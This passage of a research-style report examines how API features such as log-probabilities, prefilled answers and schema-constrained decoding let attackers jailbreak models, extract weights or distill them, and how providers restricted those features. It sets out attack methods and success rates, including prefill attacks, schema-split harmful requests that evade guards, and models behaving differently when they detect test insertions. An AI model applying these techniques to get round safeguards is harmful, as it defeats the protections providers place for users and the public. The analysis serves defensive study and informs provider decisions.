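On Pro, JULI leads clearly on both scales. On Flash, FLIP has the higher harm score and JULI the higher information score, so the ranking depends on whether the score measures compliance or useful detail. JULI's 0.41 lead in information score on Flash is also small. The information score varied by 0.52 when Wang and colleagues repeated their attack on Llama 3 8B from five random starting points.

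The JULI paper attributes the difference between the two Gemini models to the attack's reliance on the target's own knowledge, which makes it work better on more capable models. This explanation does not fit another of the paper's results. With the same five-token limit, the attack's information score was 2.21 on Llama 3 8B, higher than on Flash, a far more capable model. Differences in safety training, or in how well the component fit each model, could matter as much as knowledge.

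A test on open models gives better evidence that the harmful content comes from the target. When Wang and colleagues chose tokens using only the component's adjustments, the output was effectively gibberish. The component therefore seems to select among the target's candidate tokens while contributing little content itself.

A component trained on one model does not always work as well on another. In a test with the full vocabulary, a component trained on Llama 3 8B had an information score of 3.05 on that model, while one trained on the 3B version scored only 1.00 on the 8B model. The gap was smaller on MaliciousInstruct, a second set of harmful requests, where the scores were 2.83 and 2.12. An attacker would probably do best with log-probabilities from the exact model they want to attack.

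### How much a short list protects

Google limits the lists to five tokens, so Wang and colleagues could not test longer ones on Gemini. They used Llama 3 8B instead to measure the effect of list length. The table gives information scores.

| Tokens visible | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary | 3.05 | 2.83 |
| Top 50 | 2.67 | 2.79 |
| Top 10 | 2.09 | 1.23 |
| Top 5 | 2.21 | 1.67 |
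| No attack | 0.39 | 0.29 |

Cutting the list to five tokens removed about a third of the attack's gain on AdvBench and nearly half on MaliciousInstruct. Wang and colleagues say the decrease is not significant, which is hard to reconcile with the MaliciousInstruct result. The loss on AdvBench may be smaller than it appears, because all five repeated runs scored below 3.05, averaging 2.59. Wang and colleagues do not state how many tokens those runs used, but if the runs used the full vocabulary, the typical loss would be closer to 0.4 than 0.8.

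Steering with log-probabilities for ten tokens did worse than steering with five on both sets. An attacker who receives ten can ignore half of them, so this result must reflect chance or a weakness in the method, and it does not mean that a provider would be safer returning ten.

Truncation had a greater effect on LINT, whose information score on the same Llama model fell from 2.25 to 0.93 when Wang and colleagues limited it to five tokens. A provider that tested its interface only against LINT would have overestimated the protection from truncation.

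A short list of log-probabilities can also make safety tools unreliable. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) describes a diagnostic that tracks the scores of tokens associated with refusal and compliance as a model answers. In a simulation on Llama 3.1 8B, only 2% to 3% of the refusal tokens were among the top 20, too few for the diagnostic to work reliably. Truncation can therefore hinder an outside auditor more than an attacker, because this kind of monitoring needs many tokens that usually rank far down, while an attacker needs just one useful token on the list at each step.

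### Reading probabilities or continuing an answer

JULI relies on the attacker being able to read log-probabilities and to have the model continue a partial answer containing tokens the attacker chose. With log-probabilities alone, the attacker could see alternatives to the words of a refusal but could not make the model continue from them. The attack therefore can't work without continuing a partial answer, but how much the log-probabilities add is an open question.

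The fixed opening uses the ability to continue an answer but no log-probabilities, so it roughly indicates how much of JULI's gain is possible without them. It achieved about three-quarters of JULI's gain in information score over the unattacked model on Flash, and a little over a third on Pro. But a fixed opening is not a strong attack by itself. *Sockpuppeting*, a test of prefilling on 11 models by the security company TrendAI, found Gemini 2.5 Flash the most vulnerable, with a success rate of 15.7%. Three models could not be attacked this way because their services blocked prefilled answers.

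Comparing JULI with a fixed opening probably exaggerates the value of log-probabilities, because the opening intervenes only once. Zhang and colleagues found that models often begin a harmful answer and then switch to refusing. LINT succeeded on 26 of 50 questions when it intervened only at the first token, and on 47 when it could intervene again each time the model switched. Wang and colleagues also found that JULI changes the probabilities most at a few positions, typically where sentences begin.

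Someone who can continue partial answers but cannot see log-probabilities could also intervene repeatedly, by sampling several continuations and keeping the best each time. Weak-to-strong search does this with ordinary instructions. Wang and colleagues did not try it on Gemini, so their results don't show how much continuing partial answers and seeing log-probabilities each contributed.

Log-probabilities would at least reduce the sampling such an attack requires. If the token an attacker needs has a probability of 1% and is among the top five, one request reveals it. Without log-probabilities, the attacker would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it once.

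Log-probabilities can also help an attacker who cannot make the model continue a partial answer. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) used them to search for better prompts, checking whether each change made a compliant first word more likely. Hiding log-probabilities removed this guidance, but it did not protect the Claude models of the time. The study reports a 100% success rate against them, using either prefilling or prompts developed on other models.

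### What text alone can do

The value of the extra access also depends on how well the text-only alternatives work, and FLIP is only one of them. *Involuntary Jailbreak* reports that a single prompt worked consistently on almost all the leading models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, the attack has no specific objective, so its success doesn't show that an attacker could get an answer to a question they choose.

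A simpler method, described in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), is to repeat a request with random variations until one attempt succeeds. The study found no significant relationship between the variations that worked and the content of the request, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from giving the model more chances to answer differently.

Attackers may not need to vary their requests at all. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sent the same requests repeatedly to models running on Ollama, a program for using open models locally. The apparent success rate was 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases, 50% with a stricter automated judge, and about 42% in an informal manual review. Even at 42%, many requests that a model refuses once will eventually get a harmful answer.

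Repetition helps because small probabilities accumulate. If a model answers a request with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one answer in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 5% for half of the requests in a test and zero for the rest. The overall success rate is 2.5% after one attempt and about 46% after 50, and it can never exceed 50%. A success rate measured over a few attempts is therefore a poor guide to how often a determined attacker will succeed, unless researchers know how p varies between requests.

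Researchers have tried to predict success at large N by fitting a curve to results at smaller N. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* reported that success followed a power law, but *Escaping Alignment* (2026) re-examined the pattern and found no clean power law. It attributed a reported change in the curve at high N to the limited size of the datasets. The formula also assumes that the attempts differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test where the prompt never changed and the target ran at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, so the hundred attempts differed only through small irregularities in the computation.

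None of these repeated-sampling results includes a score for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Wang and colleagues' scales. Their comparison also does not give each method the same number of requests. JULI makes a separate request for every token, so a text-only attacker could make 200 complete attempts with the requests JULI needs for one 200-token answer. Repeated attempts with FLIP might have scored well above 1.38. JULI's lead of 1.81 points on Pro is evidence that the extra access helps, but it probably overstates the advantage over a persistent attacker who has only text.

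### How far to trust the harm scores

An information score of 3 means that an answer does what the user asked but is too simple or incomplete to be likely to cause severe harm. A score of 4 requires practical, sufficiently detailed help. The average of 3.19 on Gemini 2.5 Pro is therefore closer to basic compliance than to dangerous expertise. But Wang and colleagues do not report the distribution of Gemini's scores, and the average would be nearly the same if about 64% of answers scored 5 and the rest scored 0. That would be much more worrying than uniform scores of 3.

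To check the automated judges, two of the three researchers rated 120 answers by hand. Both automated scores ranked answers much as the people did, with correlations of 0.81 for the harm score and 0.82 for the information score. But the harm score matched the people's exact ratings less often, as measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.20 for the harm score and 0.53 for the information score, close to the 0.56 between the two people. This is a good reason to give more weight to Pro's information score of 3.19 than to its harm score of 4.19.

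The information score may still be too high, since it averaged 1.88 on these answers while the human ratings averaged 1.48. The check also covered only small open models, either without an attack or under JULI with access to the weights. It included no answers from Gemini and none produced by FLIP, so it doesn't show whether the judge scores FLIP's answers fairly.

The harm score has a more obvious fault, which is that it barely separates JULI's output from text generated from the component's adjustments alone. That text scored 2.46 on Llama 2, and JULI scored 2.52 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The corresponding information scores, 0.88 and 1.74, separate the two much better.

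Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, recommends reporting a judge's precision and recall on human-labelled answers. Precision is the share of answers marked harmful that really are, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches. Gao also recommends correcting attack success rates for precision. If a judge with 80% precision marks 60 of 100 answers as successful attacks, only 48 are real successes. Wang and colleagues' averages can't be corrected this way because they don't give a number of successes.

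In Zhang and colleagues' tests, two automated classifiers marked LINT's answers as toxic for every question on all five open models, but people accepted only 92% of the first-attempt answers as relevant, complete and clear. The manual check took more than 80 hours for 50 questions, which helps explain why larger studies rely on automated judges. Small tests also give less precise results. LINT's 76% on GPT-3.5, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 86%.

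### Access since the study

The study that Wang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 includes no closed model newer than Gemini 2.5. Google has since begun to retire both Gemini models in the study. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies Google's announcements, the Gemini API has sent requests for 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December 2026, and requests for 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

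These replacements allow neither prefilled answers nor access to log-probabilities, both of which JULI used. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* states that the model does not support prefilled answers, and Releasebot lists the same change for 3.5 Flash-Lite. A reply to J_Kvt in the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* confirms that Gemini 3 models no longer return log-probabilities. The attack as published therefore cannot run on them, but this does not show how they would respond if it could.

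Some customers may still be able to use the older Flash model through Google's separate cloud platform. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a customer cites a notice from Google that the model would enter "Extended Lifecycle Access" there in October 2026.

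## Prefilled answers and forced formats: other controls over decoding

A caller can steer a model without seeing its probabilities, by prefilling the start of an answer or by using constrained decoding to force the answer into a given format. Developers use both to make a model's output predictable, and attackers can use either to keep a model from refusing.

### What developers use them for

Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide written for earlier models, recommended starting an answer with an opening brace to get output in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. The model then starts with the data instead of an introductory sentence that the program reading the output could not parse. The guide also suggested starting with a character's name to keep a role-play consistent over a long conversation.

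Developers use constrained decoding to ensure that the whole answer is valid, which an opening brace alone does not do. They supply a schema, which lists the fields an answer must contain and the type of value each one takes. In an example from Anthropic, the model reads a customer's email and fills in the sender's name and address, the plan they want and whether they asked for a demonstration. Without a schema, the model might leave out a field or write text where the program needs a number. Developers use the same technique for tool calls, the structured requests through which a model operates other software.

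*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the procedure. At each step, a program called a completion engine checks which tokens in the vocabulary could come next without breaking the format. The decoder sets the probability of tokens that would break the format to zero and samples from the rest. Suppose a model classifying a review in one word gives "positive" a probability of 10%, "neutral" 4%, "negative" 2% and all other tokens 84%. If the format allows only the three labels, their probabilities become 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%. This is like a logit bias that bans a different set of tokens at every step.

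The format can also be as complex as the grammar of a programming language. According to *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026), vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running models locally, have grammar constraints built in, and OpenAI and the hosting company Fireworks offer them for some models.

The rescaling can make a model less safe. If the model gives refusals a probability of 99% but no refusal fits the format, the decoder removes them and scales the remaining 1% up to 100%.

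### Why a fixed opening can bypass a refusal

A model's chance of giving a harmful answer depends on how it begins:

P(harmful) = P(refusal opening) · P(harmful | refusal opening) + P(compliant opening) · P(harmful | compliant opening)

Suppose a model opens with a refusal in 98% of its answers, and 0.1% of those go on to give harmful content. The other 2% open compliantly, and 90% of those turn out harmful. Overall, 1.9% of its answers are harmful. An attacker who prefills a compliant opening makes that opening certain, which raises the rate to 90%. The attack changes the text the model continues from, but not the probabilities it assigns to continuations of any given text.

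The table compares two ways of training this model further.

| Model | Compliant openings | Harmful after a compliant opening | Harmful without prefilling | Harmful with prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 90% | 1.9% | 90% |
| Trained to refuse more often at the start | 0.1% | 90% | 0.2% | 90% |
| Trained to recover after a bad start | 2% | 10% | 0.3% | 10% |

The last two models would look about equally safe in ordinary safety tests, but prefilling exposes a large difference between them. The second is an extreme case of shallow alignment.

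A model has no separate record of who wrote the opening of its answer, so it processes a prefilled opening just as it would its own words. Some models can still detect when the opening differs in style or opinion from what they would have written. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that argued against a model's usual answer to a trivial question, such as whether it preferred independent or blockbuster games. When asked whether it had written the earlier text, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on their type, and never flagged text it had written.

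In 28% of the trials with a prefilled opening, Opus 4.5 flagged the inserted text but had still followed it. In another 12%, it returned to its usual preference without flagging anything. The model might resist a harmful prefill more than one about games, and the researchers chose trivial questions to keep refusals out of the measurement.

Detection also affects safety testing. Testers use prefilling to check, for example, whether a model will continue misconduct they have written in its name. A model that recognizes the insertion may behave better in the test than it would in actual use. In one such test, Opus 4.5 flagged 88% of the inserted histories, but Wang and colleagues could not measure false alarms because they had no genuine misconduct by the model.

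### Prefill attacks on open-weight models

The largest study of the attack is *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, from the research organization FAR.AI. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 23 strategies on 50 models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, GPT-OSS, Kimi and GLM families. Their main test used 179 harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried five versions of each strategy on every request.

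Two automated judges assessed each answer without seeing the prefill, so the attacker's own words could not count as harmful content. An attack counted as successful only if one judge rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 for usefulness to someone seeking harm and the other labelled it harmful. For comparison, the researchers sent each request 115 times without a prefill, matching the number of attempts in the attack. With repetition alone, DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests.

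Among six large recent models, the best single strategy succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, the ordinary version of Qwen3-Next and the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. An attacker who could try all 23 strategies would succeed on close to 100% of requests for nearly every model. The strategies' average success rates across the six models ranged from below 20% to 73.7%, so a developer that tests only one weak strategy could badly overestimate a model's resistance.

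Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones in the same family. In one Qwen family of reasoning models, the larger ones were more vulnerable.

Two reasoning models resisted some of the attacks. Against the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, the best general strategy succeeded on about 32% of requests, and at least one strategy succeeded on 75%. A prefill tailored to the model succeeded on 54.8%, and a further adjustment raised that to 83.8%. Against GPT-OSS, all the strategies together succeeded on only 25% of requests when the prefill was in the model's reasoning, but prefills in the final answer succeeded on at least 99%. GPT-OSS's reasoning about safety protects it, but only if the attacker doesn't bypass that reasoning.

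Bypassing the reasoning also made GPT-OSS less capable. Almost all the general strategies lowered its accuracy on a set of maths problems, normally 96.2%, by 10 to 54 percentage points. A prefill tailored to the model lowered it by only 4.8 points and still succeeded on 92.2% of the harmful requests.

The other reasoning models often produced harmful content in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successes because the content was usually well organized and detailed. Counting them this way is appropriate for a local copy, where the user can read everything the model writes, but a hosted service that withheld the reasoning would show the user only the refusal.

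The success rates are a limited measure of danger, because the requests were mostly general questions that needed little reasoning and nobody checked whether the answers were correct. Anyone able to prefill a local model could also download a version whose weights had been edited to remove refusals. Such versions of GPT-OSS and the two Qwen3-Next models answered between 78% and 98% of the requests, roughly as many as all the prefill strategies together. When GPT-5.2 compared the answers for clarity, completeness and depth, it rated the prefilled ones better in 86.9% of cases for GPT-OSS, but for the Qwen models it rated the edited versions' answers better at similar rates. For someone who has the weights, prefilling is therefore mainly more convenient, since it takes very little code and no change to the model.

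### Anthropic's removal of prefilling

In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 without support for prefilled answers, and later Claude models do not support them either. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists the uses developers lost and suggests a replacement for each.

| Former use of prefilling | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|
| Fixing the output format | A schema, or a tool with a fixed list of values |
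| Skipping an introduction | An instruction to answer directly |
| Getting past an unnecessary refusal | A clearer request |
| Resuming an interrupted answer | A new message quoting where the answer stopped |
| Repeating reminders in a long conversation | Reminders in the user's messages |

A schema enforces the format during decoding, but most of the other replacements rely on the model to follow instructions, so they offer less certainty than a prefill did. The third row shows why it was hard to keep prefilling available only to legitimate users. A developer can use a prefill to get past a mistaken refusal in the same way that an attacker can use one to get past a justified refusal.

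Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* had announced schemas in late 2025, before the change, as a public test for two earlier models, but existing software still broke. The developer ProAndMax complained in *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change* that there had been no deprecation period, and published a tool that turns prefills into instructions. The software company Agno described silent failures and malformed requests in its own framework, which it fixed in April, in *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). A user on Google's developer forum reported in *HTTP 400 Error when creating files using the Claude model* that a file-creation feature worked with Gemini but failed with Claude, apparently because it relied on a prefill.

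Anthropic may have made the change for safety, but this is an inference. Its developer documentation gives a different reason, that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most prefills unnecessary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 mentions the removal among its safety findings and calls prefilling "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models", which makes a safety motive plausible. However, the card attributes the removal only to "a change to our API" and does not state that misuse prompted it.

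There may also have been a technical reason. Prefilling already did not work with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons before answering, as Anthropic noted in 2025. Newer models use such reasoning more. This cannot be the whole explanation, because according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*, Sonnet 4.6 also rejects prefills, even though it answers without thinking by default.

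The removal covers only the answer the model is about to write. Callers can still include earlier answers in the conversation, so an attacker can invent a history in which the model has already cooperated. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was still vulnerable to this, though less so than other models.

Anthropic has since withdrawn other controls. *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that callers can no longer force that model to use a tool. That setting had ruled out plain-text replies, including refusals. Sonnet 5.5 also rejects forced tool use, along with any temperature, top-p or top-k setting. The guides explain how to adapt software to these changes but give no safety reason for them. All these models still support schemas.

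### Harmful requests hidden in a schema

The caller writes the schema, so it can contain a harmful request as well as a list of fields. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on 13 models, none from Anthropic, in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*. They first posted the study in March 2025 and later extended it to newer models.

In this attack, the required format forces certain text into the answer, whatever probability the model gives it, and the model continues from that text as it would from a prefill. A format can control more of the answer than a prefilled opening does. It can also ban the token that ends the text, which prevents a model trained to stop when its output becomes harmful from doing so. In a case study of one open model, requiring JSON reduced the probability of a refusal by about half. The researchers suggest that safety training covers few answers in such formats.

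One version of the attack puts the harmful request openly in the schema, alongside an innocent prompt. The other splits the request between the prompt and the schema so that neither looks harmful alone. The table shows the attack success rates for GPT-4o on AdvBench, where asking directly succeeded 1.2% of the time.

| What the provider checks | Request openly in the schema | Request divided between prompt and schema |
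|---|---|---|
| Neither prompt nor schema | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Schema | 3.4% | 98.1% |
| Prompt and schema together | not reported | 75.8% |

The divided attack also had average success rates of 94.3% to 99.5% on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS when no guard checked the schema.

These rates overstate how much schemas help an attacker, because AutoDAN-Turbo, which uses only the prompt, succeeded 96.0% of the time on GPT-4o without a guard. With a guard in place, AutoDAN-Turbo's rate fell to 26.0%, while the divided attack's stayed at 75.8%. The guards were not identical, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that schemas help attackers most when the provider screens prompts well.

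Circuit breakers, a form of safety training that acts on the model's internal state, help somewhat. In a test of 50 requests on Llama 3 8B, they reduced the success rate of the open version of the attack from 84% to 32%. When Zhang and colleagues combined this version with AutoDAN-Turbo, the rate was 78% even with circuit breakers.

### What a provider can check

Checking the schema as well as the prompt nearly eliminates the open version of the attack. Judging the two together is harder, because the guard has to predict how the model will interpret the combination. Llama Guard, the best of the guards tested, detected only 28.6% of the divided attacks. When the attacker sent the two halves in separate messages, GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 24.2% to 5.3%, because the guard examined one request at a time. Rereading the whole conversation at every turn would address this, but Zhang and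 colleagues think it would take too much computation.

A provider can also check the finished text, where the two halves of a divided request appear together. The guards in these experiments examined only what the caller sent, so the 75.8% does not show how well the attack would work against an output filter. Zhang and colleagues are sceptical of such filters because of delay, cost and false alarms, and because an attacker can make a harmful answer look like a record from a legitimate safety test. That disguise matters less if the provider blocks any text containing usable instructions for serious harm, whoever asked for it, though this would inconvenience some safety researchers.

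They also propose keeping refusals possible under every format, for example by reserving a refusal token that no schema can ban. Anthropic may already do something with a similar effect. PhyseaWiki, an unofficial reference site, quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that an answer may not match the schema if the model refuses. Developers then have to write software that can handle a refusal where it expects data.

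Zhang and colleagues informed OpenAI and Google in early 2025 but cannot see what either company changed. Their later results on GPT-5, which was released after that disclosure, suggest that any changes had not fixed the weakness by then.

### Withdrawing a control

A hosted service can remove a control from new models, as Anthropic did with prefilling, but older models that still have the control can stay in use for a long time. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 still accept prefills, and Anthropic notes that Sonnet 4, which it has retired from its own service, remains available through Amazon and Google.

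Once a model's weights are published, its developer cannot disable prefilling. Users who run the model locally control the software, so they can prefill an answer just by adding words to the input. A company hosting an open model could refuse prefills, but many do not. Wang and colleagues found 22 models that accepted them through OpenRouter alone, and a customer whose host refused could switch to another or run the model locally. Any lasting resistance to prefills in an open model therefore has to come from its weights.

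## Why providers restricted log-probabilities, and what the restriction costs

JULI, the attack on Gemini, needed both prefilling and log-probabilities. OpenAI and Google have also cut back access to log-probabilities. Their 2024 restrictions responded to a threat to trade secrets rather than to harmful answers. Two groups of researchers had shown that API users could combine log-probabilities with logit bias to learn a model's internal size and recover part of its weights.

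### What outputs reveal about the final layer

At each step, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of the list is the model's hidden dimension. The final layer, a large table of weights W, converts the hidden state h into one logit for every token:

z = W · h

A language model's vocabulary is much larger than its hidden dimension. The first Llama models, for example, had vocabularies of 32,000 tokens but hidden dimensions of 4,096 to 8,192. The logits therefore cannot all vary independently, and researchers call them low-rank.

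Suppose a model has a hidden dimension of two and a vocabulary of three tokens, and two prompts produce the logits (2, 1, 3) and (1, 4, 5). Every other output must be a weighted sum of these two. A third prompt might produce (4, 9, 13), which is the first list plus twice the second. However many outputs a caller collects, only two are independent, so the caller can infer that the hidden dimension is two.

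*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) tests this on six open models with known dimensions. For five of them, the count was off by at most one. For GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions. An attacker can also recover the final layer's weights from the same outputs, except for an unknown transformation that mixes the hidden dimensions.

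Commercial services did not return every logit, but OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the top five tokens and accepted logit bias. A caller could add a large bias B to token i, which pushed it into the top five, and compare its log-probability y with that of the usual top token, R:

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

In the soup example, a bias of 10 on "salty" gives log-probabilities of about 0 for "salty" and −8 for "hot". The difference is 8, and subtracting the bias leaves −2, so the original logit for "salty" is 2 lower than the one for "hot". Each request gives the relative logits of four tokens this way, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 requests per prompt.

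With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on five of its models.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding the dimension | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 version | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

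OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness and published an estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They measured a dimension between 4,600 and 4,650 but guessed that the true value was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs would inflate the measurement. Known models with that dimension have around 7 billion parameters, though some designs have many more and use only some of them at a time.

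Neither group came close to copying a working model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the final layer and no immediate practical consequences of learning that layer. The attack mainly revealed facts about a model's size that companies had kept secret.

### The changes in 2024

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) reports that by March 2024, OpenAI's logit bias no longer affected which tokens appeared in the list of top log-probabilities. Callers could still use both features, but they could no longer push a token onto the list to read its log-probability.

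The change also made some jailbreaks harder. The same paper describes using the trick to read the probability of a chosen target text, which helps attackers find prompts that make a model produce that text.

The restriction made extraction take more requests but didn't prevent it. A caller with only logit bias can still find each logit by trial and error. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, the best method of this kind took 3.7 requests per logit, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were available. Finlayson and colleagues add that the part requiring the most requests needs doing only once. After someone has collected enough full outputs to describe everything a model can produce, they can publish the result, and others can reconstruct new outputs from far fewer requests.

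### Which models return log-probabilities

In 2021, OpenAI's GPT-3 interface returned log-probabilities for 100 tokens at each position. Access has since become narrower and less predictable. Hsiao (2026) compiled the following record in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*.

| Model | Release | Log-probabilities | Maximum number of top tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Yes | 20 |
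| o1 | December 2024 | No | – |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Yes | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | In some configurations | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | In some configurations | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Yes | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | No | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | No | – |
| All Claude models | – | No | – |

The record ends in March 2026, before GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so it shows a trend but not what the newest OpenAI and Google models allow. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) also lists two other generations after March, GPT-5.5 in April and GPT-5.6 in July.

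When they tested JULI, Wang and colleagues gave a limit of five tokens for Gemini 2.5's log-probabilities, but a limit of 20 is better supported. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) gives a documented range of up to 20 for Google's interface, and Liu, Evans and Xiong also list 20 for Gemini in *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026). Google may have raised the limit after the JULI experiments, or its services may have had different limits. If attackers could get log-probabilities for 20 tokens, the published results may understate what JULI could do.

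The GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 entries are also less certain than they appear. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reports getting five top tokens from GPT-5.1, but only one from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which produced a server error when asked for more. Another user later requested 20 top tokens from GPT-5.4 successfully, but the same request to GPT-5.4 mini failed. The general server error suggests a fault more than a policy, because OpenAI has a specific message for requests it means to reject, that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models".

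Other services vary just as much. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues tested every model they could reach on OpenRouter, counting each provider's version of a model separately. Of these 710 endpoints, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. Fireworks and Microsoft's Azure returned them for five tokens, xAI for eight and the others for 20.

### What the providers have and have not explained

The 2024 changes have a documented cause, but the later withdrawals do not. OpenAI's error message gives a rule for reasoning models but no reason for it. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, another thread on the same forum, a developer asked whether log-probabilities would come back. Another user guessed that OpenAI had dropped them because it was already altering the returned values to hide information about special tokens.

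Providers may withhold log-probabilities to protect hidden reasoning, since returning them for every token would expose the reasoning that many providers conceal. However, this does not fully explain their absence, because a provider could return them for the final answer only. Log-probabilities may also be less useful for the final answer, because a model that has reasoned its way to a conclusion may give it a probability close to 100% whether or not it is right.

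Another possible motive is preventing jailbreaks. Google withdrew log-probabilities with Gemini 3 in the same year that the JULI paper appeared, but the timing alone is weak evidence that jailbreaks were the reason. Providers may also worry about people extracting private or copyrighted text from a model's training data, the risk that Liu, Evans and Xiong study. Any of these motives would justify some restriction, so it is hard to infer the actual one from the restriction alone.

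### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A competitor can use it to copy expensive abilities without permission. Log-probabilities are useful for this because they contain more information than the chosen words.

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, measured how much different outputs help in copying a model. They fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on grade-school maths, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then trained copies of the original model on various outputs from the fine-tuned one.

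| Outputs available to the copier | Accuracy of the copy | Share of the improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the top tokens | 8.8% | 12% |
| Probabilities of all tokens | 26.9% | 56% |
| Worked solutions as text | 43.0% | 96% |
| Worked solutions and logits | 45.7% | 103% |

The first two rows understate how useful probabilities can be, because those copies learned only from the improved model's predictions on the text of the questions, not from its solutions. A copier who can read probabilities while the model writes its answer also gets the answer. On a programming task, the probabilities of the top tokens alone recovered 46% of the improvement, about the same as those of all tokens, and generated text recovered all of it.

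The last two rows better match the choice a provider faces, because its customers receive text either way. Adding logits raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance given three training runs per method and 500 test questions. The combined method also used extra training text. On this evidence, withholding log-probabilities does little to stop someone who can still collect the answers. However, the models were very small, and the copy started from the same base model as the original, which makes copying easier. Log-probabilities might also let a copier use fewer answers, which would matter to a provider that limits how many each customer can request.

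Anthropic has imposed a different restriction, citing distillation. Its interface sends customers Claude's reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks", which they return with each new message so that Claude can build on it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a user could edit the part of the conversation that precedes a block and get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning inside. Anthropic says such edits are common in large distillation campaigns, which often use thousands of fake accounts. It warns that the distilled models can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards.

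The interface now checks that everything before a thinking block is unchanged. If anything has changed, the interface returns an error or, if the developer prefers, removes the block and continues. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts.

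Anthropic acknowledges that developers also edit earlier messages for legitimate reasons, such as shortening a long conversation or changing which tools the model can use, and it has added other ways to do both. According to its technical guide, also called *Preserved thinking*, a developer who deletes a password or personal data from a conversation must also delete every later thinking block, and Claude then continues without that reasoning.

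Claude has never returned log-probabilities, so this case does not explain why OpenAI and Google withdrew them. It is consistent with Nie and colleagues' finding that a model's written reasoning is more useful than its token probabilities to someone trying to copy the model.

### Detecting silent changes

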